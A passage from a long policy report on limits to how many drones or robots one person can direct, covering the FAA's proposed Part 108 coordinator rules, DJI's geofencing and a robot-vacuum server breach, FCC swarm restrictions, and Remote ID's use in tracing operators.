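Moving responsibility to the company makes sense for errors like the one in Orlando. If a badly designed checklist lets someone load the wrong settings, suspending that person's licence doesn't fix the checklist, but the company can. However, a company's complexity can also make it hard to tell who was responsible, and an employee with no licence to lose has less personal reason to refuse a manager's unsafe instruction.

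### How many drones per coordinator

The draft sets more precise limits on the size of fleets than on the work of each person. According to the law firm Pillsbury, permit holders would be capped at 100 drones for delivery and 25 each for farming, surveying and government-related work. But another legal summary, *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), puts the farming cap at ten active aircraft. A company that wants a larger fleet would need a certificate.

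A cap of 100 drones applies to a delivery company as a whole, not to each coordinator. The company could have five coordinators with 20 drones each, or ask the FAA to accept fewer coordinators. According to Nilsson, a company may not give a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case.

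The words "emergency conditions" could greatly reduce the permitted number. If each drone needs a minute of the coordinator's attention every two hours, the fan-out equation gives a theoretical limit of 120 drones. But if a storm forces every drone to land with ten minutes of battery left, and each landing needs a minute of the coordinator's attention, the coordinator can land only ten. If the drones can choose safe landing sites and land by themselves, the emergency may need almost no attention from the coordinator.

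Regulators therefore need to know how busy the coordinator usually is and what the drones do when nobody helps them. An ANZEN report hosted by the FAA includes a method for choosing how many crew a given number of aircraft needs. The method starts with an analysis of the crew's tasks and includes tests in simulation and in flight. For the storm example, a useful test would make all the drones request help at once. Testing one failure at a time would miss the problem that left Waymo's cars waiting in San Francisco.

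Case-by-case review is more flexible than a fixed ratio like the one China reportedly sets for robotaxis, but it makes the limit harder to predict. Two companies with similar drones could get very different limits until the FAA has made enough decisions to set a precedent. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the draft rule inconsistent about supervision. In some situations, such as routine inspections of electrical substations, the draft rule would let one supervisor oversee many automated missions with only broad control.

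### Objections from pilots and industry

Counts of the comments on the proposal differ widely. The official record in FAA (2025) lists 1,025,014, while VAI's *Part 108*, from a trade association for helicopters and other vertical-flight aircraft, reports nearly 3,100 by the October 2025 deadline. Bulk submissions may explain the difference. Neither count is a good measure of how many people understood the proposal.

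DroneUp, a drone-delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot, even though the change could lower its staffing costs. It argues that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous title without the standards of established aviation jobs. At a minimum, it wants a new title and training modelled on an existing, more comprehensive requirement. The FAA argues that automation has changed the job. Both could be right, since a coordinator may not need to know how to steer but does need to know when to ground twenty drones. A certificate based on handling emergencies could test that knowledge without bringing back the old pilot exam.

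A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would leave most of Part 108 alone and add an option for licensed pilots to make simple flights, including manual flights and preset mapping routes. The draft rule instead calls for a simplified interface with no manual steering, which DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) also lists among the industry's concerns. A small surveying firm with one drone and an experienced pilot has a good argument against this, because complying with a rule designed mainly for fleets would mean buying automation it doesn't need.

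Pilots of crewed aircraft are more worried about collisions. Jack Daleo, who covers drones for the magazine FLYING, reports that groups representing private and airline pilots fear the proposal would increase the danger to crewed aircraft. Under certain conditions, the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions, including for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and for flights over the most densely populated areas.

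This dispute is partly about how many drones one person can direct. Under Part 107, the pilot or an observer must watch the sky around each drone. A coordinator with twenty distant drones can't do that, so electronics have to detect other aircraft, and the electronics may miss an old aeroplane that transmits nothing. DroneUp wants all crewed aircraft to be required to carry equipment that makes them electronically visible. This would help the drones, but the pilots of crewed aircraft would have to pay for a problem that drones created. The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026 (FAA, 2026). Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

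Supporters have a strong argument that the waiver system favours companies that can pay lawyers and wait a long time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praises the move from waivers to a permanent framework that allows large operations, though it also wants changes to the text. But the move may harm companies that already have waivers, which would eventually expire under the draft, and DLA Piper reports concern about this.

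### Europe's approach

The European Union also requires special approval for one person to fly several drones, but it keeps the pilot as a separate legal role. It sorts flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights are in the "open" category and need no individual authorisation. A light show or delivery fleet with several drones per pilot normally falls into the "specific" category, in which the company or person running it submits a risk assessment to a national authority. The authority can set conditions for that operation.

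Part 108 would make the American and European systems more alike, since both would require an organisation to show that its ratio of aircraft to people is safe. The American draft would go further and remove the pilot certificate. Europe still requires a person with a qualification they can lose, and also makes the company responsible for equipment and procedures. Europe's approach is probably safer while regulators are still learning how coordinators behave in emergencies, but it may keep staffing costs higher than necessary as the drones improve.

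### What licensing can do against misuse

Licensing gives police a clear offence. Someone flying ten drones without a waiver is breaking the rule whether the purpose is an attack, a prank or an unlicensed light show. Part 107 also requires a pilot to show the certificate to any federal, state or local police officer who asks. An officer who can find the pilot can act on a violation before learning why the drones are there.

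That offence will become less useful as lawful fleets spread. Suppose police in a city get 20 reports a year of one person flying several drones, and two of those flights are malicious. If lawful fleets raise the number of reports to 2,000 and two flights are still malicious, the malicious share falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. Police would need a fast way to check which company a drone belongs to, and broadcast identification helps only if the drone transmits it. Asking the person for a pilot certificate would no longer establish whether the flight was lawful, because a lawful coordinator might not have one.

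Licensing also gives lawful operators something to lose. A pilot who misuses a drone risks one certificate, but a company that tolerates misuse could lose its approval for a fleet of 100, so it has good reason to watch its staff. The draft also requires operators to record each flight's path, purpose and assigned personnel, and to report to the FAA any security breach that leads to loss of control. These requirements would be most useful against an employee who uses a legitimate fleet to do harm, or an outsider who breaks into its control system.

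The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which helped write the draft, responded to security worries by proposing checks rather than a limit on the number of drones per person. Supervisors, coordinators and some other staff would undergo checks that could cover watchlists, immigration status and fingerprint-based criminal records. The TSA already screens people who apply for remote pilot certificates, but doesn't take their fingerprints. Delivery companies would also need a TSA security programme. According to Nilsson's summary, the draft includes cargo controls to keep out explosives, and the agencies asked for comments on how the security requirements should apply.

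When each person directs more drones, there are fewer people to vet, which can be good or bad. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants intends harm and the checks catch half of those who do. A company with 100 drones could employ 100 pilots with one drone each, or five coordinators with 20 each.

| | 100 pilots | 5 coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one malicious person gets through | About 5% | About 0.25% |
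| Drones that person can direct | 1 | 20 |
| Average number of drones in malicious hands | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With coordinators, the average is the same, but failures are rarer and much worse. The company or the TSA could spend the savings on more careful checks of the five. If those checks caught 80% of malicious applicants instead of half, the average would fall to 0.02. However, someone who has no criminal record and isn't on a watchlist could still pass.

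Fewer staff also means fewer colleagues who might notice something wrong, and a licensed organisation may consist of only one person. According to Nilsson, the draft exempts a certificate holder who performs every function alone from several of the safety-management requirements. This is reasonable for a one-person surveying business, where there is nobody else to attend safety meetings, but the person directing the drones would also be the supervisor responsible for stopping their misuse.

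These rules constrain only people who seek approval. Someone who buys drones without applying can ignore the limit of one as easily as the limit of 100. A licensing rule would hardly have hindered the alleged White House plotters. The one-aircraft rule has limited how many drones lawful companies assign to each person, but it doesn't limit what the software can do once someone else has a copy.

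## Manufacturer limits: DJI's no-fly software and a fleet breach

A limit built into a drone's software reaches every buyer, so it might stop someone a licensing rule can't, such as a person who buys ten drones and never applies for permission to fly them. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, used software like this for more than a decade to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive places. In January 2025 it stopped blocking those flights in the United States.

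DJI's software limited where people could fly but not how many drones they could fly at once. A limit on numbers would need many of the same parts, including a connection between the company and every machine. That connection is itself a danger. In early 2026, a man who wanted to drive his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that he had access to about 7,000 of the vacuums.

### How the no-fly zones worked

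Geofencing is drone software that warns against or blocks flight in listed areas. DJI introduced its version in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of those areas (Fortune, 2015).

After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of central Washington and block flights around more than 10,000 airports. The company called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI wouldn't force most owners to install it. Later that year DJI added temporary no-fly zones, for example above forest fires.

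Some people have good reasons to fly in these places, such as a firm inspecting an airport's roof, so DJI let users unlock many of the zones.

| Type of zone | What the drone did | Who could fly there |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Showed an alert | Anyone |
| Authorisation | Stayed on the ground until the user unlocked the zone | Anyone with an account linked to a payment card or mobile phone number |
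| Restricted | Stayed on the ground until DJI approved a request | People with proof of permission, usually from a regulator or whoever managed the site |

In its documentation for app developers, DJI explains that it tied each approved area to the user's account. The app then fetched the approvals from a server, where DJI grouped them by aircraft serial number. One request can cover several pilots and several drones of the same model, according to *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone*, a guide from the drone retailer heliguy. DJI's system therefore linked people, drones and permissions, but the company used it only to control where drones could fly.

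### Why DJI switched to warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own zones in the United States with official FAA data. Its no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app shows an alert that the pilot can dismiss. The company had made similar changes in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

DJI mainly argues that the pilot is responsible for obeying the law. DroneXL (2025) reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace. Regulators had also gone more than ten years without requiring geofencing, as an FAA spokesperson confirmed in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*.

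The company's practical complaints are more persuasive. Welsh said that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A roof inspector there could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for someone at DJI to review the same flight. DJI adds that its zones around airports followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's map, so pilots could get conflicting answers about where they could fly.

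Emergency crews faced the same delays. Wayne Baker, who works with them for DJI, gave the example of searching for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death. It had been paying staff to process requests around the clock, and The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* lists savings on staff among the effects of the change. DJI said cost wasn't a primary consideration.

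Brendan Schulman, Welsh's predecessor, criticised the decision. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer, and he worried most about pilots who don't know the rules. DJI replied that the European change had shown "no evidence of increased risk". But that change reportedly left mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports in place, so it provides no evidence about the effect of removing them. When The Verge asked whether DJI had studied the risk of abuse beforehand, the company cited Europe again and did not describe a study.

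Days before the American change, a small DJI drone damaged a plane that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The old zones were still in force, so the collision is better evidence of gaps in the old system than of danger in the new one, though it made the timing of the change look terrible. It also weakens DJI's claim that authorities can rely on Remote ID, the radio signal that identifies a drone, because the drone weighed less than 250 grams and may not have had to transmit the signal.

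Welsh said of the no-fly zones, "It was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong". He is probably right about anyone with patience or skill. But blocking careless pilots makes the malicious ones easier to find. Suppose 1,000 people a year would fly into the airspace around a group of airports, 990 by mistake and ten on purpose. Without geofencing, security staff have to pick out ten deliberate flights among 1,000. If geofencing stops 95% of the mistakes but only two of the deliberate flights, about 58 flights remain, and eight of them are deliberate. In this example, geofencing barely reduces the threat, but it raises the deliberate share from one flight in a hundred to about one in seven.

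### American restrictions on foreign drones

While DJI was loosening its own limits, the US government was restricting the company's products. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorisation needed for import or sale. Shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep flying them (FCC, 2025).

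The FCC has since made exceptions, including one for toy drones. In July 2026 it extended exemptions until January 2028 for some drones and components made outside China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). The same month, it proposed ending imports and sales of older models as well. One proposal covers equipment from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that this proposal would not make flying an existing drone illegal. Another covers "military-grade" drones, including those designed to fly in swarms.

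DJI is fighting these restrictions in court. It sued over the FCC listing in February, calling the decision "procedurally and substantively flawed", Commercial UAV News reports. In a separate case in August, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

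The restrictions target the supply of machines, which the sceptics consider the main constraint on attackers. They work slowly because people can still make millions of flights with drones they already own. They could also make manufacturers' limits less effective in the United States if buyers switch from a company with a working system of accounts and permissions to suppliers without one.

### What a cap on units would need

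A manufacturer could in principle let each account have no more than, say, five drones in the air. It might work like this:

1. The buyer proves who they are and opens an account.
2. The manufacturer links each drone's serial number to an account.
3. Before take-off, the drone asks a server for permission.
4. The server counts the drones that the account already has in the air and refuses a sixth.
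5. When a drone lands, the server makes its place available to another.

DJI's unlocking system already had accounts, serial numbers and a server. To enforce a cap, it would also have needed to count each person's drones and identify people more reliably. A payment card or phone number is weak proof of identity, because many people have several. With a cap of five, someone who wants to fly 50 drones needs ten accounts. If they have to borrow nine of them from other people, they again face some of the risk that an accomplice will refuse or inform. If each person has the invented 2% chance of doing so, there is about an 82% chance that none of the ten does, compared with 98% for one person alone. The real gain from the cap would probably be smaller, because someone who lends an account may not know what it is for.

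The drone also has to reject software that the manufacturer didn't write, or an owner could install a version that doesn't require permission. Manufacturers prevent this with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The drone checks the signature before it runs a program. Signatures protect the cap only while the key stays secret and the checking program has no serious flaws.

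The connection is harder to guarantee, since people fly drones on farms and mountains with no phone signal. The server could issue permission in advance that lasts for a day. This keeps the count accurate, but the manufacturer can't withdraw permission before the day ends unless the drone reconnects. The manufacturer also has to decide whether drones can fly without permission when its server fails. Keeping them on the ground means one fault could stop every rescue team that uses them from flying, but letting them fly removes the cap whenever the connection is lost.

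A cap in the remote controller would avoid some of these problems, because a controller that works with only one drone at a time needs no server. But someone could buy ten controllers and start ten preset flights in turn, so the cap would make flying many drones at once more expensive without preventing it.

A server-enforced cap has an advantage over most of the limits in earlier sections because it limits the number of machines regardless of how much attention they need. It would restrict drones following a fixed plan without piloting as much as a sophisticated swarm. But a cap of five would have affected few of the attacks Haugstvedt counted, because most involved a single drone.

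Light shows, delivery companies and fire departments would need higher limits. DJI's system could probably have handled exceptions, since users named particular pilots and drones in their unlock requests, and verified government users had extra options. But each exception gives attackers a reason to steal the account that holds it.

### A proposal to restrict swarming

The closest American proposal to such a cap would restrict drones by what they can do, without limiting the number of units per account. In a July 2026 notice on "military-grade" drones, the FCC (2026) proposed barring the import and sale of foreign-made drones in seven categories, including swarming. The swarming category covers flight-control systems specially designed for drones that coordinate with one another without human intervention. It also covers drones built for synchronised formations, with light shows given as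 an example.

The FCC argues that swarms "can overwhelm defenses" and are harder to detect and track. Its notice exempts drones made in the United States, purchases for the federal government and anything people already own. A company with American-made drones could therefore sell one customer a swarm of any size. *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the rules as proposed on 1 December 2026.

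FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, supports defining the banned drones by their capabilities. A seller can't escape such a rule by changing a brand name. The drawback is that a capability can have many uses. Timm, writing in a gun magazine, points out that thermal cameras, another of the seven categories, are among the most useful tools for search and rescue. The FCC expects little economic harm because recreational pilots, who make up most of the market, are unlikely to fly such drones.

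Representatives of the light-show industry met FCC officials in October to object to the label. Manufacturers warned that switching quickly to American equipment could make shows less safe because there are few domestic suppliers, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Drone Light Show Industry Urges FCC Not to Classify Its Equipment*. Sheriffs and farmers also objected, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. The 98.6% figure is a poor measure of public opinion because people who would lose equipment have the most reason to comment.

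The wording also leaves a large gap, because coordination depends mostly on software. An ordinary drone that its owner later adapts to fly in a group was neither "specially designed" nor "purpose-built" for it. A numerical cap would better address the fear of swarms. It would let a rescue team use two drones with thermal cameras while stopping an unapproved account from launching fifty plain ones. But it would require the accounts and servers described above, whereas customs officers can enforce an import ban without them.

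### Open-source software and home-built machines

Some drones have no manufacturer that could impose a cap. ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source flight programs, so anyone can read, copy and change their code. They run on parts from many suppliers, and people can use them without an account or a company's server. If either project added a limit of five drones per person, users could keep an older copy or publish a new version without it.

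This openness lets lawful users such as universities test new ideas without asking a company for access, and a small firm can repair its drones after the supplier goes out of business. But the developers can't control what people do with their work. ArduPilot's code of conduct is against knowingly helping anyone weaponise the software. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Ukraine had used ArduPilot in its airfield strike.

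A government could try to regulate parts instead. The FCC's list includes flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone stable, so it also affects some home-built drones. But a flight controller holds no record of how many other drones its owner has, and parts made in the United States or bought earlier remain available.

A manufacturer's cap would therefore mostly restrict people who use a product unmodified. An AI model's refusal might stop much the same people, those who act on impulse or lack technical skill. A cap would have little effect on a group that builds its own drones, but it could still be worthwhile because the lone attackers described earlier have the most to gain from directing several drones and often rely on commercial ones.

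### A promise not to weaponise robots

In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that makes them work, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

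The pledge is about weapons, so it doesn't limit how many robots one person may direct. Its promise to vet customers could matter for large orders, because a buyer who wants fifty walking robots is likely to attract questions. It offers less protection once a robot has been sold, since the customer may have given a false reason for buying it, and can resell or modify it later. The letter set no penalty for a company that ignored such abuses.

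To act after a sale, a company would have to find out how customers use its robots and be able to disable them remotely. Customers may not want a connection that powerful, even if they trust the company.

### Access to 7,000 robot vacuums

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo, a home vacuum with cameras and a microphone, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. When his own app connected, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026).

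The access covered live video, sound and the vacuums' movements, and he could generate floor plans of strangers' homes. *The Verge* (2026) described a live demonstration in which thousands of vacuums appeared, each sending data every three seconds. A social-media post in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the total at more than 10,000 robots. According to TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), however, about 3,000 of the devices were power packs, which leaves about 7,000 robots.

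DJI attributed the breach to an error in how its servers checked permissions. It said it found the problem itself in late January and fixed it in early February, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. The automatic fixes went out on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL (2026) reported that at least one flaw was still open on 17 February, and TBPN Digest counted two open flaws on 26 February, including one that gave indirect access to other people's video.

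Azdoufal's access to 7,000 robots doesn't mean he could have directed each one individually. Looking through each camera for five seconds would take almost ten hours. Sending every vacuum the same simple command would take far less attention and is the more worrying possibility, though none of the reports describes him trying it.

The breach seriously challenges the sceptics' case. Azdoufal bought one vacuum and got access to about $14 million worth of them. The owners had already unpacked, charged and placed the machines, so he needed no crew. An intruder who takes over a fleet can therefore avoid the shortages of machines and labour that stopped other attackers.

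Robot vacuums can do only limited physical harm, so the main danger here was spying on people at home. An intruder also has to work with the robots wherever they already are. Most camera drones are switched off in a bag most of the time, while delivery drones and robotaxis are active, connected and near people. It therefore matters a great deal which outside commands those machines accept.

### When robots can infect one another

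The danger remains even without a central server. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners used to set up several Unitree models, including two robot dogs and two humanoids. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, and that robot could then take over others nearby. Unitree, which had signed the 2022 pledge, said it had fixed most of the problems.

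A flaw like this spreads only between robots that are close together, so a warehouse with fifty of them is at greater risk than fifty homes with one each. But it is harder to repair than DJI's was, because the flaw is in the robots themselves. Each one needs an update, and some owners won't install it. The central connection that exposed 7,000 DJI vacuums also let the company protect them all at once by correcting its servers, and DJI secured most of what was exposed within days.

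### Limiting what the connection can do

A manufacturer that can stop every unit has a connection to every unit, and an intruder may be able to use it too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cap would prevent one misuse of 20 drones each year but requires a connection to 100,000 drones. If an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over all of them, an average of 1,000 drones a year would be taken over, fifty times as many as the cap protects from misuse. The chance would have to be below 0.02% for the cap to reduce the total number of drones misused.

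This calculation counts drones without measuring the harm they could do. Twenty drones that an attacker has chosen and prepared are much more dangerous than a random twenty in people's cupboards. It also counts the whole risk of the connection as part of the cap's risk, but many manufacturers already have that connection for updates and apps. A cap that used it would add less risk than the example suggests.

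Manufacturers can reduce the damage from a breach by restricting what the connection allows. A server that can make a drone land, but can't steer it, is less useful to an intruder. Even a stop command can cause problems, since Waymo's stationary cars blocked roads in San Francisco, and a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls on whatever is below. The machine should therefore respond to a stop command by choosing a safe place to stop. The manufacturer could also require two employees to approve any command to the whole fleet.

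A cap on units could be one of these protections. DJI's servers treated a login for one vacuum as proof of owning thousands. A separate check limiting each household account to five vacuums would have reduced the breach from about 7,000 homes to a handful, provided the check didn't have the same flaw. Azdoufal would have had no reason to get around the limit, since he only wanted to drive his own vacuum.

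## Attribution: Remote ID and finding the operator

If licensing rules and manufacturers' limits fail to stop a drone attack, police have to identify the drones, locate where their commands came from, and prove who gave them. Most drones in the United States must broadcast a Remote ID signal, which helps police identify a drone and find its controls but can't prove who was using them. In Europe, police have identified very few of the people behind the suspicious drone sightings of 2025 and 2026.

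### From a radio signal to a name

The FAA's *Drones with Standard Remote ID* lists what a drone with built-in equipment broadcasts from take-off to shutdown:

- its serial number
- its position, altitude and velocity
- the position and elevation of its control station, which is usually the controller in the pilot's hands
- the time
- whether it is in an emergency

The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Minimum message elements broadcast by standard remote identification unmanned aircraft* lets a drone send a temporary session ID instead of its serial number. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, but it transmits the take-off point rather than the pilot's current position, so it is less helpful for finding a pilot who has moved. Drones with neither built-in Remote ID nor a module may generally fly only in areas the FAA has set aside for them.

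Most phones within range can receive the Remote ID signal, according to *UAS Remote Identification FAQs* (2024), but it contains no personal information. Only the FAA can match the identifier to its registration records, though authorised police and national security staff can request the match. A neighbour with the right app can see where a pilot is standing but can't look up the pilot's name.

For a police officer, the process would go roughly like this:

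1. The officer picks up the signal on a phone or a dedicated receiver.
2. The officer drives to the control station while the drone is still in the air.
3. A colleague looks up the serial number, or asks the FAA for the owner's identity.
4. The police work out whether the owner or somebody else was flying.

The pilot's position matters most during the flight. Suppose a drone stays up for 20 minutes, police notice it after five, and an officer takes ten minutes to drive to the pilot. The officer arrives five minutes before the flight ends and may find the pilot holding the controller, even if police don't get the owner's name for another day. Once the pilot has left, the serial number becomes the better lead.

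A name in the register doesn't show who flew the drone. The owner may have lent, sold or lost it, or the registered owner may be a company. Being near the scene doesn't prove that someone flew the drone either. On the night of 9 August 2026, a security guard saw drones over a gas treatment plant in northern Germany and went along the fence to look for the people flying them. He found two people in balaclavas. One headbutted him, and both escaped. Investigators had still not established whether the pair had anything to do with the drones, according to *In Germany, over a thousand drones recorded over critical infrastructure* (2026).

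### Whether American police can use it

*Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a way for police to look up registrations, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app that would connect to it, but neither had a timetable. GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* adds that finding the operator is one of the biggest challenges police face with unauthorised drones, and that local forces may lack the technology to read Remote ID signals.

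By January 2026 the FAA had built a lookup tool called DiSCVR, which shows authorised users a drone's registration, compliance and flight permissions. DHS agencies can now use it. According to GAO, the Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone information. That is odd, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department and led the arrests in the alleged White House plot. FBI agents can presumably still ask the FAA for a name, but that takes longer than looking it up.

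At a conference in Virginia in March 2026, the FAA also showed police an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO closed its recommendation about helping local police after seeing the slides, but they are weak evidence that officers in other states know how to use the app. DHS expected to finish its own work by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation to DHS as open.

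By June 2024, the FAA had accepted more than 300 declarations that a drone or module met the Remote ID rule. Compliant equipment is therefore available, but the number of declarations is a poor guide to how many flights comply, because operators may not use the equipment or keep it working. To measure compliance, researchers would have to detect drones by some other means, such as radar, and check how many were also broadcasting Remote ID.

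Some of the 50 silent drones may be exempt or faulty, or a building may have blocked their signals. Others may belong to people who don't want to be found. A false signal could do more damage than a missing one, because it could send officers to the wrong place or implicate an innocent owner. None of the items on the FAA's list proves that a message is genuine, so police should treat a broadcast as a tip and look for a witness, a video or the drone itself to support it.

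Remote ID can be useful even when attackers don't transmit it. The FAA presents it partly as a way to tell compliant pilots from people who may pose a risk. If radar shows 100 drones around a stadium and 95 are broadcasting plausible identities, police can start with the other five. This only works if they have radar or a similar sensor, since a Remote ID receiver can't detect a drone that isn't broadcasting.

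### How often European police found the operator

The European sightings aren't a direct test of the American system, but the European Union requires many drones to broadcast similar information. The most useful numbers come from Germany, where the federal criminal police (BKA) counted 747 suspicious incidents and 1,068 drones from January to August 2026. German news organisations obtained the confidential BKA paper containing these figures and reported that police identified operators in only isolated cases. Even twenty such cases would be less than 3% of the incidents.

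In July, in one of the more serious cases, police in Bavaria detained a Moldovan citizen whom they suspect of using a drone to watch a plant owned by the defence company KNDS, possibly for Russia.

*Germany registers over 1,000 suspicious drone flights* (Dockery, 2025) reported the BKA's count shortly before the end of 2025. The final total for that year was about 1,300, or about 108 incidents a month. The rate has fallen slightly in 2026, to 93 a month.

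Regional authorities also rarely identify a drone's operator. Graupner (2025), in *Drohnensichtungen über kritischer Infrastruktur in Bayern*, asked the Bavarian government about drones over critical infrastructure such as power plants. The interior ministry listed 25 cases in the first nine months of 2025 and had no confirmed findings about who was responsible. The count covered only politically motivated offences. It was also preliminary, so investigators may have identified some of those responsible later.

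Companies report somewhat better results. In Strategy&'s *Perspektiven zur Drohnendetektion und -abwehr* (2025), a survey of German experts, 65% of those whose organisations had experienced illegal drones said nobody had identified the culprit, and 13% said the culprit had received a penalty. People could tick several answers, some may not have known the outcome, and an organisation with ten incidents may have answered only once, so the remaining 35% is not the share of culprits found.

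A low identification rate can also mean there was no drone to trace. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 because of flying objects that many people took for a possible attack. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that a nine-month investigation found no evidence that the objects were drones. The police couldn't rule out drones either. They closed the case without suspects, according to the Shepparton News. When the broadcaster TV 2 asked all twelve Danish police districts about their investigations into that month's sightings, eight had reached a conclusion, and none of the eight could confirm that illegal drones had been there, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

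Official counts often mix real drones with mistaken sightings. The German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern recorded 39 reportable sightings in the first half of 2026, compared with 37 in all of 2025. *Mehr meldepflichtige Drohnen-Vorfälle* (2026) notes that these figures don't show how often a drone was present, who was flying it or why. Reports may rise partly because more people are watching the sky.

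In Belgium, political accusations have gone further than the criminal investigation. In January 2026 the interior minister said the security services had established that a state, most likely Russia, was behind more than 550 drone cases since October, according to Fakti's *Belgian services* (2026). sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026) reports that by April, federal prosecutors had 29 files on about 40 incidents and no firm conclusion about where any of the drones had come from. Both accounts could be accurate, because intelligence services can judge that a state is responsible without knowing who flew the drones, while prosecutors need a defendant.

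We can learn little from these incidents about one person directing many drones. If each of Germany's 747 incidents involved at least one drone, no more than 321 can have involved two or more, so at least 57% involved just one. Police are mostly failing to find the operators of single drones, which should be the simplest case.

### When one person directs a hundred drones

If a hundred drones have one pilot each, police have a hundred people and up to a hundred control stations to look for. If police had a 5% chance of finding each pilot during an attack, independently of the others, they would almost certainly find at least one, and that person's phone might lead them to the rest. If one operator directed all hundred drones, the chance of finding anyone at the controls would be 5%.

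Physical evidence, however, can make a person who directs many drones easier to find. Suppose each drone that police recover has a 2% chance of leading them to its buyer. If they recover a hundred drones and the chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will lead to a buyer. If one person bought all the drones, police will have found the person behind the whole attack, whereas a buyer who was one of a hundred pilots may know only about their own drone.

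| | 100 pilots with one drone each | One operator with 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one person at the controls | 99% | 5% |
| Chance that a recovered drone leads to a buyer | 87% | 87% if the clues are independent, 2% if they all succeed or fail together |
| Drones that the buyer probably accounts for | 1 | 100 |

The assumption of independence is doubtful for a single buyer, because someone who hides one purchase well has probably hidden the others in the same way. That would bring the chance down towards 2%. But the buyer also has to avoid a mistake a hundred times. Accounts create a similar risk, since even a careful person who logs in once under a real name may connect every drone to it. The true figure is probably between 2% and the one that assumes independence.

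More machines also give investigators more to compare. In August 2026, German media reported that a third drone had turned up near Leipzig/Halle airport, where an attack with an explosive-laden drone had already taken place. DW's *Can Germany defend itself against drone attacks?* (2026) reports that journalists began to suspect a larger plot than the authorities had disclosed. The German government blamed Russia for the attack, which Moscow denies. Matching parts or software can link incidents that look separate, but a match doesn't by itself show who launched either drone.

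The operator may also be out of reach. ABC News' *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (2026) covers a report concluding that Russia probably launched drones at European countries from ships. Local police can't walk up to a control station at sea. If somebody loaded the mission beforehand, nobody may be at the controls during the flight. The control position in a Remote ID message would then lead to an unattended device at best, though the launch site could still hold evidence.

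The crew may be easier to find than the operator. The people who take a hundred drones to the launch site and set them out may appear on cameras or leave fingerprints on the batteries. A crew member can then identify the operator, unless the organisers kept the two apart. If autonomy replaces the pilots but not the crew, police therefore have more leads than they would expect from the operator-to-unit ratio.

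### Better records

Broadcast signals reach only nearby receivers. If each receiver could detect drones up to one kilometre away, a city of 300 square kilometres would need at least 96 receivers, and more in practice because their coverage areas would have to overlap. Sending the same information over the internet would avoid most of the expense of these receivers and could leave a record for police to search later.

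The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) proposed that most drones send their identity and position to a service company over the internet while also broadcasting them by radio. It would have let drones limited to flying within 400 feet of their control station use the internet alone. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), kept the broadcast requirement but dropped the internet one.

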